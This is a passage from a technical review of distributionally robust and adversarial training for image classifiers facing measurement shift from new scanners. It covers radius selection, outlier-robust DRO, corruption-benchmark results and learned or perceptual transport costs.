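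4. Scan some of the scenes twice on the same device. If those pairs are almost as far apart, the distances mostly reflect noise or poor alignment rather than the change of device.
5. Train at several radii, from zero up to the estimate, and choose the one with the best accuracy on labelled images from a device that supplied no training data.

The estimate applies to the devices in the pairs, and a new scanner may differ more. With pairs from several devices, the spread of their estimates gives some idea of how much more. Accuracy on the device used for tuning can't serve as the final result, because the radius was chosen to suit that device. With three scanners, one could train on A, choose the radius on B and report accuracy on C.

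Choosing the radius by testing on more images from device A would usually lead to a value near zero, since robust training tends to reduce accuracy on that device. Those images contain no information about the shift. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible from the training sample alone.

A radius that is too small can be noticed during training, because the network's predictions and its accuracy on the held-out device barely differ from those of a network trained with ERM. A failed search for harmful images produces the same result, so it helps to check that the perturbed images use up the allowed distance and have a clearly higher loss than the originals.

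If the radius is too large, accuracy on ordinary images falls and the predicted probabilities flatten towards each class's overall share. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image. The ball keeps labels fixed, so no distribution in it can raise that loss. Once every more informative network has a worst-case loss above 2.30, the flat predictions are optimal. A worst-case training loss that stays near 2.30 is therefore a sign that the radius may be too large.

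Sometimes no radius between these extremes is useful. Li and colleagues give an example with the loss |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1, and z equals 1 throughout the training data. With an order-1 ball of radius r, the worst-case loss is

(1 − x) + rx = 1 − (1 − r)x.

The best decision is x = 1, the same as ERM's, for every r below 1, and x = 0 for every r above 1. Choosing x = 0 ignores the data and gives a loss of 1 for every z. A deep network will usually change more gradually as the radius grows, but this abrupt change is a good reason to try several radii instead of assuming that a moderate one gives moderate protection.

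### When the estimate is wrong

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of misjudging a shift's size or direction, using a newsvendor problem rather than images. A seller stocks two products, each with an average demand of 50, and has room for 105 units in total. An unsold unit costs 1, while a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Average demand then shifts by a distance of 16, and the team tried DRO radii from a third of that distance to four times it.

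Whether DRO helped depended on the direction of the shift. DRO tends to stock more of product 2, because running out of it is expensive. When demand rose mainly for product 2, DRO could beat ERM even with a radius that was much too small. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO stayed close to ERM at small radii and did increasingly worse as the radius grew beyond the true shift. In a separate test with the correct radius and random directions, DRO helped in some directions and hurt in others, but the gains tended to be larger than the losses.

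Their ambiguity set contained only normal distributions with a shifted mean. An unrestricted order-1 Wasserstein ball would have given the same stock levels as ERM, because it raises the worst-case loss by the same amount at every stock level.

They compared DRO with robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a tolerated loss τ. It looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ τ + k · W₁(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q.

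This method excludes no distribution, but the loss it permits rises with distance. It could do better than DRO when the size of the shift was badly underestimated and the shift's direction was favourable, but DRO did better once its radius exceeded the true shift. In a second problem, about stocking ten shops, an overestimated radius made DRO order far too much, which made it substantially more expensive than ERM when initial stock was cheap.

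We can infer little about image classifiers from the sizes of these effects, because they come from a problem with two products rather than 150,528 pixel values. But the direction of the shift should still matter. A correct radius helps only if guarding against the worst direction also helps in the direction of the new device's shift, and with far more directions available, the two seem less likely to match by chance.

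Long and colleagues ran a test on images using conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The method scores each label as one minus its predicted probability and includes every label whose score is below a threshold. The team set the threshold using 1,000 clean ImageNet validation images, then tested a ResNet-152 on noisy, blurred and foggy versions of the other 49,000. Without any allowance for shift, the sets contained the right label 87% of the time at the mildest of five levels of Gaussian noise and 50% of the time at the most severe.

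They then allowed every score to move by up to 0.002 and 2% of the scores to change by any amount. They had chosen this budget so that one of their methods would reach 90% at the mildest level. Their best method met a stricter target, which was to reach 90% in at least nine out of ten random draws of the clean images. It met this target at the two mildest levels of all three corruptions, but did worse at higher levels because the shift exceeded the fixed budget.

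A larger budget would have made the sets less informative. For the mildest motion blur, that method already raised the median set size from 1.8 labels to 6.8. A DRO version had a median of 10.7 labels and included all 1,000 classes in 34% of trials, because its threshold exceeded the highest possible score. This version added 0.02 to account for the finite sample, ten times the 0.002 by which it allowed scores to shift.

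These tests limit changes to scores rather than pixels, and the network was not retrained. They still show that too large a limit produces prediction sets that contain every label, much as too large a ball in training produces flat predictions.

### Faulty training images

So far, the ball has been centred on correct measurements. Suppose instead that a fault turns 1% of the training scans completely white. If the correct scans have an average brightness of 0.5, each white image is at least 0.5 × 388 = 194 from any of them. The distance between the faulty and the correct training data is then about 1.9 for p = 1, 19.4 for p = 2 and 194 for p = ∞. The radius must be at least that large just to include the correct data from the old scanner.

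Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, address this by leaving a small fraction ε of the data out of the comparison. Their distance is

W_p^ε(P̂, Q) = inf {W_p(P′, Q) : TV(P′, P̂) ≤ ε},

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the data that one has to replace to turn P̂ into P′. With ε = 1%, the white scans no longer add anything to the distance. The radius can then reflect the change of device.

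An adversary could misuse this freedom by placing a fraction ε of the images extremely far away, where the loss is enormous. Nietert and colleagues therefore also require the average squared distance from a central point z₀ to be at most σ². They estimate z₀ with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging. For a slightly modified version of the distance, the worst-case loss is

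inf_{λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0} {λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ^p + CVaR_{1−ε}[sup_z {ℓ(z) − λ₁‖z − z₀‖² − λ₂‖z − Z₀‖^p}]}.

Compared with ordinary Wasserstein DRO, this adds a penalty for distance from z₀ and replaces the average over training examples with CVaR, which here drops the fraction ε with the lowest penalised losses. A remote outlier is penalised for its distance if it stays where it is and for the move if it goes back towards z₀, so CVaR tends to drop it.

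Nietert and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 10% of the data corrupted. Its loss was close to the best achievable on clean data (low excess risk) whenever the assumed fraction of outliers was at least the true one, including when it was twice as large. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO did much worse. To match their best guarantees, one needs to know, to within a constant factor, the size of the ordinary perturbations and either the fraction of outliers ε or the spread of the clean data.

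This is difficult to apply to image classifiers. The efficient algorithm requires a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, and a deep network's loss generally does not have this form. For order 1, the guarantee also contains a term proportional to √(dε), where d is the number of values per example. If 1% of images are faulty (ε = 0.01) and each image has 150,528 values, √(dε) is about 39, in units of the data's largest standard deviation in any direction. Nietert and colleagues can replace d with a smaller number k if the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the values, but this is not normally true of a deep network.

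The limit on squared distance is also weak for images, because pixel values are bounded. If ordinary images lie about 97 from the average image, a white scan is only about twice as far away, and the average squared distance rises by about 3% if 1% of the images are white scans. A simple check for extreme average brightness would find these scans before training. Subtler faults, such as a few slides scanned out of focus, are harder to find, but they distort the radius less because the faulty images lie closer to the correct ones.

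## How classifiers trained against pixel perturbations fare on measurement shift

The perturbation balls that people usually train with are too small to contain a new camera's images, so the inequality behind DRO doesn't bound the loss on those images. Training against pixel perturbations might still help by making a network less sensitive to input changes in general. Several teams have tested this, mostly on simulated shifts.

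### The common-corruption tests

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the standard tests, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in 2019. These contain copies of the ImageNet validation images and the CIFAR-10 test images, distorted by 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Three types add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the image (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The usual score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations. Researchers normally keep the corruptions out of training so that the score reflects robustness to unfamiliar changes.

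The average weights all 15 corruptions equally, including snow and frost, which do not come from the camera, so it can hide how a classifier performs on the one corruption that matters at a particular site.

The published ImageNet-C files contain a small measurement shift from JPEG compression. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of the images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% of the published files, which were compressed after the noise was added. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though people can hardly see the difference between the images.

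### Gains on CIFAR-10 and losses on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that another team had trained against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value. It was more accurate on average across the corruptions than an ordinary network. Training on images with added Gaussian noise gave a similar average, with larger gains on noise and smaller ones on blur. But on the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

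They concluded that researchers on adversarial examples and researchers on corruptions "seem to be attacking essentially the same problem in two different ways". Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They tested two adversarially trained ImageNet networks that other teams had released. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. The table shows some of the ResNet-152 results, averaged over the five severities.

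| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Motion blur | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Snow | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG compression | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Fog and contrast account for about half of the drop in the average. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had an extra denoising layer, so training was not the only difference.

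Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on clean images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. The ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted images was 52% of its accuracy on clean ones. At the same ratio, the adversarially trained network would have scored 31.5% on corrupted images rather than 29.1%. By this rough calculation, its lower clean accuracy accounts for about three quarters of its ten-point deficit.

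### Tuning the radius

Both of these comparisons used networks trained with a radius chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tuned the radius by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on the corruptions, a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel value gave 82.7%, and the customary 8/255 gave 73.8%. At 8/255 they did not see the gain that Ford and colleagues had reported, though they used a different network and training settings.

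A limit on Euclidean distance worked slightly better. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by radius, with zero standing for ordinary training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
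| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

A radius of 0.1 gave the best average across corruptions and kept accuracy on clean images at 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. The best radius for a single corruption was zero for fog and contrast, and ranged from 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise among the others.

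A perturbation at the full radius of 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half a step on a scale of 0 to 255. Kireev and colleagues found that the corruptions move an image much further, by average distances ranging from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. These distances are all well outside the ball, so the gain of almost nine points did not come from including the shift in the ambiguity set. Adversarial training worked here as a regulariser, much like a penalty on large weights.

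For these corruptions, a radius estimated from paired captures would have been 4 to 130 times the best value. Training with a radius of 1 already gave a lower average than ordinary training, even though 1 is smaller than every distance except that of the mildest defocus blur. A search over radii therefore needs several values close to zero.

They chose the radius using the test corruptions, which could inflate the result. When they chose it again using four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), the CIFAR-10 radii stayed the same. But these four closely resemble some of the fifteen test corruptions, so the check doesn't show that a radius tuned on one kind of shift works for a very different kind.

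The difference between datasets remained after tuning. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels, training with the best Euclidean radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Limiting the change to each value instead gave 47.7%. Larger images may be harder for this method. They have 49 times as many values as 32 × 32 images, so the same change to every pixel produces seven times the Euclidean distance, yet the largest Euclidean radius in the search was 0.2. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 55.2%, but the comparison favours this method because the tests include noise.

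Adversarial training with the Euclidean limit also improved calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.6 to 10.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, and slightly, from 10.0 to 9.4, on ImageNet-100. With the limit on each value, the gap on ImageNet-100 rose from 10.0 to 12.4. A variant that replaced pixel distance with a relaxed perceptual distance raised corruption accuracy a little further, to 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet-100, but didn't recover the accuracy lost on fog and contrast.

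### A Wasserstein penalty with data augmentation

DRO-Augment, which combines a gradient-norm penalty with data augmentation, is a more direct test of Wasserstein DRO. Hu and colleagues used three augmentation methods. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, AugMix combines several altered versions of an image, and NoisyMix blends images inside the network and adds noise. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method, first without the penalty and then with it.

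| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C, no penalty | CIFAR-10-C, penalty | CIFAR-100-C, no penalty | CIFAR-100-C, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 79.7 | 81.2 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| AugMix | 87.1 | 88.2 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| NoisyMix | 91.2 | 91.7 | 71.0 | 71.6 |

On the seven types of noise and blur, they report a median gain of 3.1 points and a maximum of 12.7, against 1.1 points overall. The augmentation matters far more than the penalty. On CIFAR-100-C, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 47.9% to 49.2%, while the three augmentation methods alone raised it by between 5 and 23 points. (NoisyMix has an advantage on the noise tests, because it trains with noise.)

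When added to Mixup, the penalty lowered accuracy on some of the most severe corruptions. Accuracy on contrast changes in CIFAR-10-C fell from 65.1% to 61.2%. In CIFAR-100-C, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 48.7% on elastic distortion and from 11.7% to 10.0% on Gaussian noise, so the penalty did not help against noise in every case. With AugMix and NoisyMix, the penalty slightly improved average accuracy on contrast. Hu and colleagues list contrast adjustment among AugMix's operations, which may be why the penalty did no harm in those cases.

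Kireev and colleagues also trained a network with a gradient penalty, without the other augmentation. It averaged about 78% on CIFAR-10-C, roughly halfway between ordinary and adversarial training. A gradient penalty is equivalent to adversarial training for small enough perturbations, so the difference suggests that even a radius of 0.1 is too large for the penalty to reproduce its effect.

DRO-Augment's results come from 32 × 32 pixel images, one network architecture and simulated shifts. The smallest gains, such as NoisyMix's gain of about half a point, are also hard to distinguish from chance. When Kireev and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model three times, its corruption accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

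The 2026 experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest a benefit of similar size. Their coordinated perturbations beat ERM by about one point on CIFAR-10's corruptions, though they also used small images. The earlier studies used ResNets and similar convolutional networks, and none tested a large pretrained transformer, so their figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain or lose. Kireev and colleagues also cite Taori and colleagues, who found in 2020 that improvements on synthetic shifts do not necessarily carry over to real ones.

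### Noise and the nearest error

The improvement on noise has a geometric explanation. Suppose a classifier has a flat decision boundary, and an image lies at a distance d from it. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value also has standard deviation σ in the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The probability μ that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

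where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away.

In a 224 × 224 colour image, this noise has a length of about 38.8, or 167 times the distance to the boundary. Nearly all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker moves straight towards it and needs only 0.23. We would therefore expect a network that makes a few errors under noise to have small adversarial perturbations.

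Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest misclassified image. Most of the distances were close to the formula's predictions. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, so the formula can be far off for the nearest error.

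A bound also holds without assuming a flat boundary. For any classifier whose error rate μ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary achieves the bound. With σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of at most Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million.

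This is the strongest part of the analogy with adversarial robustness, but it has two limits. The inequality applies to images that already contain noise, and a low error rate doesn't guarantee a large distance, since a small region of errors could lie close to many images. Ford and colleagues also found that one adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise, an exception they attribute to its decision boundary being far from flat.

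Because of this link, accuracy under Gaussian noise can also be used to check whether a defence resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only made harmful images harder for gradient ascent to find, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Running this test is easier than designing a stronger attack, but passing it is little evidence of robustness to other measurement shifts.

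### Shifts that move every image together

A brightness offset of 0.1 moves an image as far as the noise above, a distance of 38.8, but it moves every image in the same direction. An image crosses the boundary if it moves a distance of 0.23 towards it, which requires the offset's direction to tilt only a third of a degree from parallel to the boundary.

If 1,000 images of one class are all 0.23 from the same flat boundary and each gets its own noise, about 10 will cross it. If a camera instead adds the same offset to every image, either none or all 1,000 will cross. When the offset is as long as the noise and has a random direction, the chance that all cross is about 1%, so the error rate averaged over many such cameras is the same as for noise. But a hospital has only a few cameras, and the classifier could get the whole class wrong on images from one of them. Real offsets also don't have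 random directions. If colour or brightness helped the classifier tell the training classes apart, an offset in that direction is much more likely to cause errors.

Moving the boundary further away would help if it kept the same orientation, but adversarial training can also change the orientation. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image the score

w₁a + w₂b,

where a is the strength of a coarse pattern, b is the strength of a fine texture, and a positive score is correct. Let a = 0.5 and b = 0.2. With weights of 1 and 10, the score is 2.5 and the distance to the boundary is 2.5/√101 ≈ 0.25. With equal weights of 1, the score is 0.7 and the distance is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.49. Training against an attacker therefore favours equal weights. However, the first classifier tolerates a change of up to 2.5 in the coarse pattern alone, and the second tolerates only 0.7. The worst-case distance has doubled,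 while protection against this particular shift has fallen by more than two thirds.

Something like this may explain the losses on fog and contrast. Both corruptions make large changes at low spatial frequencies, where photographs have most of their variation. Rusak and colleagues cite a Fourier analysis by Yin and colleagues that links the frequencies in each corruption to the robustness of differently trained networks. Other training methods have the same problem as adversarial training. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. The gradient penalty of Kireev and colleagues also lowered accuracy on both.

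Low frequency cannot be the whole explanation. A uniform change in brightness has the lowest possible frequency, yet adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 lowered accuracy on brightness in CIFAR-10-C by only 1.3 points, compared with 11.0 for fog and 12.9 for contrast. The strongest brightness changes even moved images further. The loss may be small because ordinary photographs vary a lot in brightness, so networks learn to ignore it with any kind of training. Slides from a single scanner may not vary enough for a network to learn this.

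Another possible explanation is that low contrast shrinks the brightness differences in an image until an attacker could erase them. If the two sides of an edge differ in brightness by 0.3, they differ by only 0.03 at a tenth of the contrast. An attacker who may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can erase a difference of up to 0.063 by darkening the brighter side and brightening the darker one. A network trained against this attacker has to avoid relying on such faint edges, but a low-contrast image may contain nothing else to rely on. Fog also reduces contrast, while a brightness offset preserves it unless values clip. This explanation fits less well with the CIFAR-10 experiments at the smallest radius, 0.01, where training still lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by four points.

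Whichever explanation is right, the result should concern anyone training a classifier for stained tissue, because weak staining also reduces contrast. Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp avoids some of the loss of accuracy. It trains on both clean and perturbed images and keeps separate normalisation layers for each. Using the clean layers at test time, it scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and averaged 82.9% over all the corruptions. Its accuracy on contrast was still almost eight points below that of ordinary training.

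### Searching for an image or for a kind of noise

Attacks also differ from sensor changes because an attacker searches for errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With effectively unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult, whereas adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when the attacker could use only images that the task might produce.

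This suggests that much of adversarial training uses images that would rarely occur in practice. A new scanner may still cause problems, because its images can also lie outside the set that the old scanner could produce.

Rusak and colleagues' results show how much the search for a harmful perturbation matters. An attack designed separately for each image reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1% using perturbations with a Euclidean length of only 0.12. They also trained a small network to generate the most harmful noise it could without seeing the image, choosing each pixel's noise independently. The median length needed to cause an error was about 16 for this noise and 39 for plain Gaussian noise.

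They then trained classifiers against such a generator, updating the two networks in turn and keeping half of each batch clean. When neighbouring pixels could have related noise, the noise had a Euclidean length of 70, more than 20 times the usual limit in adversarial training on images of this size. Yet accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.1%, and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.4%. Because the generator can't adapt its noise to individual images, it is closer to a sensor with one set of noise properties than to an ordinary attacker, and the classifier can resist it without losing accuracy elsewhere.

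The search itself contributed less than these figures suggest. On the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the method scored 47.0% and training with ordinary Gaussian noise at a well-chosen strength scored 47.1%, compared with 42.3% for the original network.

Noise training has its own tuning problem. Kireev and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained only on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images, so it had adapted to one setting of the sensor. Training on a mix of clean images and images with stronger noise raised average accuracy on the corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because the ball of perturbations it trains against also includes every smaller perturbation.

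## Learning the distance that defines the ambiguity set

Plain pixel distance measures a change by its sum of squares, so a ball large enough to include a brightness offset of 0.1 can also include images with a lesion painted out. The natural remedy is a distance that is small for changes a sensor makes without affecting the label and large for changes that turn one class into another. A ball of small radius would then extend far along the first kind of change and hardly at all along the second.

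### A price for each direction

The Mahalanobis cost is the simplest way to do this:

c(z, z′) = (z − z′)ᵀM(z − z′),

where z and z′ are images written as lists of pixel values and M is a matrix that sets the price of each direction. If M is the identity, this is the ordinary squared distance.

Let u be the unit vector in the direction that brightens every value of a 224 × 224 colour image equally. Suppose M weights squared changes along u by 0.0001 and those in every direction at right angles to u by 1. The distance for the brightness offset of 0.1 then falls from 38.8 to 38.8 × √0.0001 ≈ 0.39. Painting out a 20 × 20 pixel lesion with a contrast of 0.2 still has a distance of 6.9, because very little of that change lies along u. If each image can move a distance of at most 0.4, the ball contains the offset, and the adversary can erase a lesion of that size only if its contrast is below about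 0.012.

Nobody needs to choose M by hand. Blanchet, Kang and co-authors (2019), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, learn it from pairs of examples that should be near each other and pairs that should be far apart. For a change of scanner, the procedure would be:

1. Collect near pairs by scanning the same tissue on two devices, and far pairs by taking images of different classes from one device.
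2. Choose M to make the near pairs as close as possible while keeping the average distance between the far pairs above a fixed level.
3. Train as for any Wasserstein ball, but use the new cost in the search for harmful images.

For a small radius ε and an order-2 ball, the third step adds a penalty of about

ε · √(E[gᵀM⁻¹g])

to the average loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The inverse matters here. A direction that is cheap to move in gets a heavy penalty on sensitivity, and an expensive direction gets a light one. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe an older result of the same kind for linear regression. If an adversary may change the column of data for feature i by a length of up to c_i, the worst case equals the ordinary error plus Σ c_i|β_i|, where β_i is the weight on that feature.

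Blanchet and co-authors tested the method with linear models on tabular data, and it is much harder to apply to pixels. For a 224 × 224 colour image, M has about 11 billion distinct entries. The SCORPION collection has 480 matched sets of five scans each, which provide at most 480 × 4 = 1,920 independent differences between scanners, or 1.3% of the 150,528 directions in such an image. In practice, one would have to restrict M so that a few directions have their own weights and the rest share one, or apply the method to a lower-dimensional representation of the image.

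### Distance between features

A network's own features are one such description. Volpi, Namkoong and co-authors (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, took the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues and measured the transport cost in the last hidden layer. If h(x) is that layer's output for image x, their method searches for an image that maximises

ℓ(θ; x, y₀) − γ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖²,

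up to a constant factor in the penalty. The label stays fixed, but the pixels may change a lot as long as the features do not. Training alternates between two phases. The first updates the network on the current dataset for a set number of steps. The second perturbs the images by gradient ascent and adds the results to the dataset with their original labels. After a few rounds, the network trains on the enlarged dataset.

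The method of Volpi and co-authors needs labelled images from only one source. Because the distance to the new domain is unknown in advance, they also trained several networks with different values of γ and used the most confident one for each test image. They reported gains over ERM on several unfamiliar digit datasets after training on MNIST, and on simulated street scenes in unfamiliar conditions. House numbers differ from handwritten digits in content as well as in how they were recorded, so these results concern a broader shift than a change of sensor.

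If distance is measured in the last hidden layer, a small ball around an image's features mostly contains versions of the image that the network already classifies correctly. This layer feeds a linear classifier, so a prediction can change only if the features move far enough. Suppose the right class leads the runner-up by a score of 4, and the weight vectors of the two classes differ by a vector of length 2. The features then have to move by at least 4/2 = 2 before the runner-up's score can exceed that of the right class. A ball with a radius below 2 therefore excludes any version of this image from a new scanner that the network would misclassify as the runner-up.

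Feature distance also has no fixed scale. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, points out that multiplying the features by a constant and dividing the input to the next layer by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Doubling the features, for example, quadruples the squared feature distance. The same γ can therefore describe different ambiguity sets at different points in training, unless the features come from a separate, frozen network.

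### Distance as people see it

Perceptual distances aim to give small values to pairs of images that look alike. The most common one is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and co-authors introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations in several layers:

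d(x, x′)² = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (a_lp(x) − a_lp(x′))‖².

Here a_lp(x) is the vector of channel activations at position p in layer l, rescaled to unit length. N_l is the number of positions in the layer, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its weight in w_l. Zhang and co-authors fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted versions of an image patch looked closer to the original.

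Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a distance of this kind for adversarial training in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Their algorithm alters each training image by gradient steps that raise the loss, with a penalty if the perceptual distance exceeds a limit, and then updates the classifier on the altered image. The distance can come from a fixed network or from the classifier being trained. The method does not require paired captures or images from a second device.

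Laidlaw and co-authors tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack, including colour changes and small spatial distortions, without training on any of the five. Accuracy against the strongest attack for each image was more than double that of the next best method. One learned distance can therefore cover several kinds of change, but each attack was still designed to cause an error on a particular image. On common corruptions, Kireev and colleagues saw only small gains from a relaxed perceptual distance.

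Visibility is also a questionable guide to whether a change affects the label. A different stain colour is obvious but does not change the diagnosis. Removing a faint lesion of a few pixels does change it, and may be almost invisible. A perceptual distance could therefore assign a large distance to the scanner's effect and a small one to the lesion's removal, which is the opposite of what the remedy requires. This is less of a problem for photographs of everyday objects, because removing an object large enough to name is usually noticeable.

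### Fitting the whole set to data

More recent work fits the ambiguity set to the decision or to evidence about a model's errors. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) trains the transport cost on the loss of the final decision. The method starts with an ordinary cost and resamples the training data with replacement. It then chooses the smallest radius at which the ambiguity set contains a chosen share of the resampled datasets, such as 90%. Each iteration solves the robust problem, computes how the worst-case loss depends on the cost matrix, and adjusts the matrix to lower that loss. The method adds a penalty if too many of the resampled datasets fall outside the ambiguity set.

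Learning the distance makes it larger in the most harmful directions. In one portfolio problem, moves towards bad returns counted as longer, which made the decision less cautious and improved its performance on the true distribution. The penalty is essential. When Ohnemus and colleagues removed it, the set could shrink until it no longer contained the true distribution.

This objective could be dangerous for a new camera, because the resampled images all come from the old one. If the new camera shifts images in a harmful direction along which the old data hardly vary, training would probably assign a large distance to that direction and leave the new camera's distribution outside the ambiguity set. The method would need to resample across devices instead. It also solves the robust problem as a convex program with a unique solution, and training a deep classifier is not such a problem. The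 tests covered only portfolios and linear regression. Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that the resampling step achieves the intended coverage.

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, replace the ball with the distributions that a generative model can produce. Their problem is

min_w max_θ E_{x∼P_θ}[f(w, x)] subject to J(θ, P₀) ≤ ε,

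where w stands for the classifier's weights, f for its loss, θ for the weights of the generator and P_θ for the distribution of its output. J measures how badly the generator reconstructs the training distribution P₀. The generator can be a diffusion model, which turns noise into data step by step, or a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a few numbers and decodes them.

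After training the generator on ordinary data, the algorithm repeats two stages. In the first, it changes the generator so that its output raises the classifier's loss, with a penalty on reconstruction error weighted by μ. The algorithm raises μ when the error exceeds ε and lowers μ otherwise. In the second stage, it trains the classifier on a dataset produced by the generator.

The constraint limits KL(P₀‖P_θ), the reverse of the divergence in the usual reweighting sets, so the generator may produce images that do not resemble any in the training data. But it must also keep producing the old ones. If the images of old and new scanners do not overlap at all, an equal mixture of the two has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69, a mixture with 90% new images has log 10 ≈ 2.30, and the new scanner alone has an infinite divergence. Including the equal mixture still gives some protection: if its loss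 is at most 0.2 and losses cannot be negative, the new scanner's loss is at most 0.4. (Most generators add some random noise to their output, which makes the divergence for the new scanner finite but possibly huge.)

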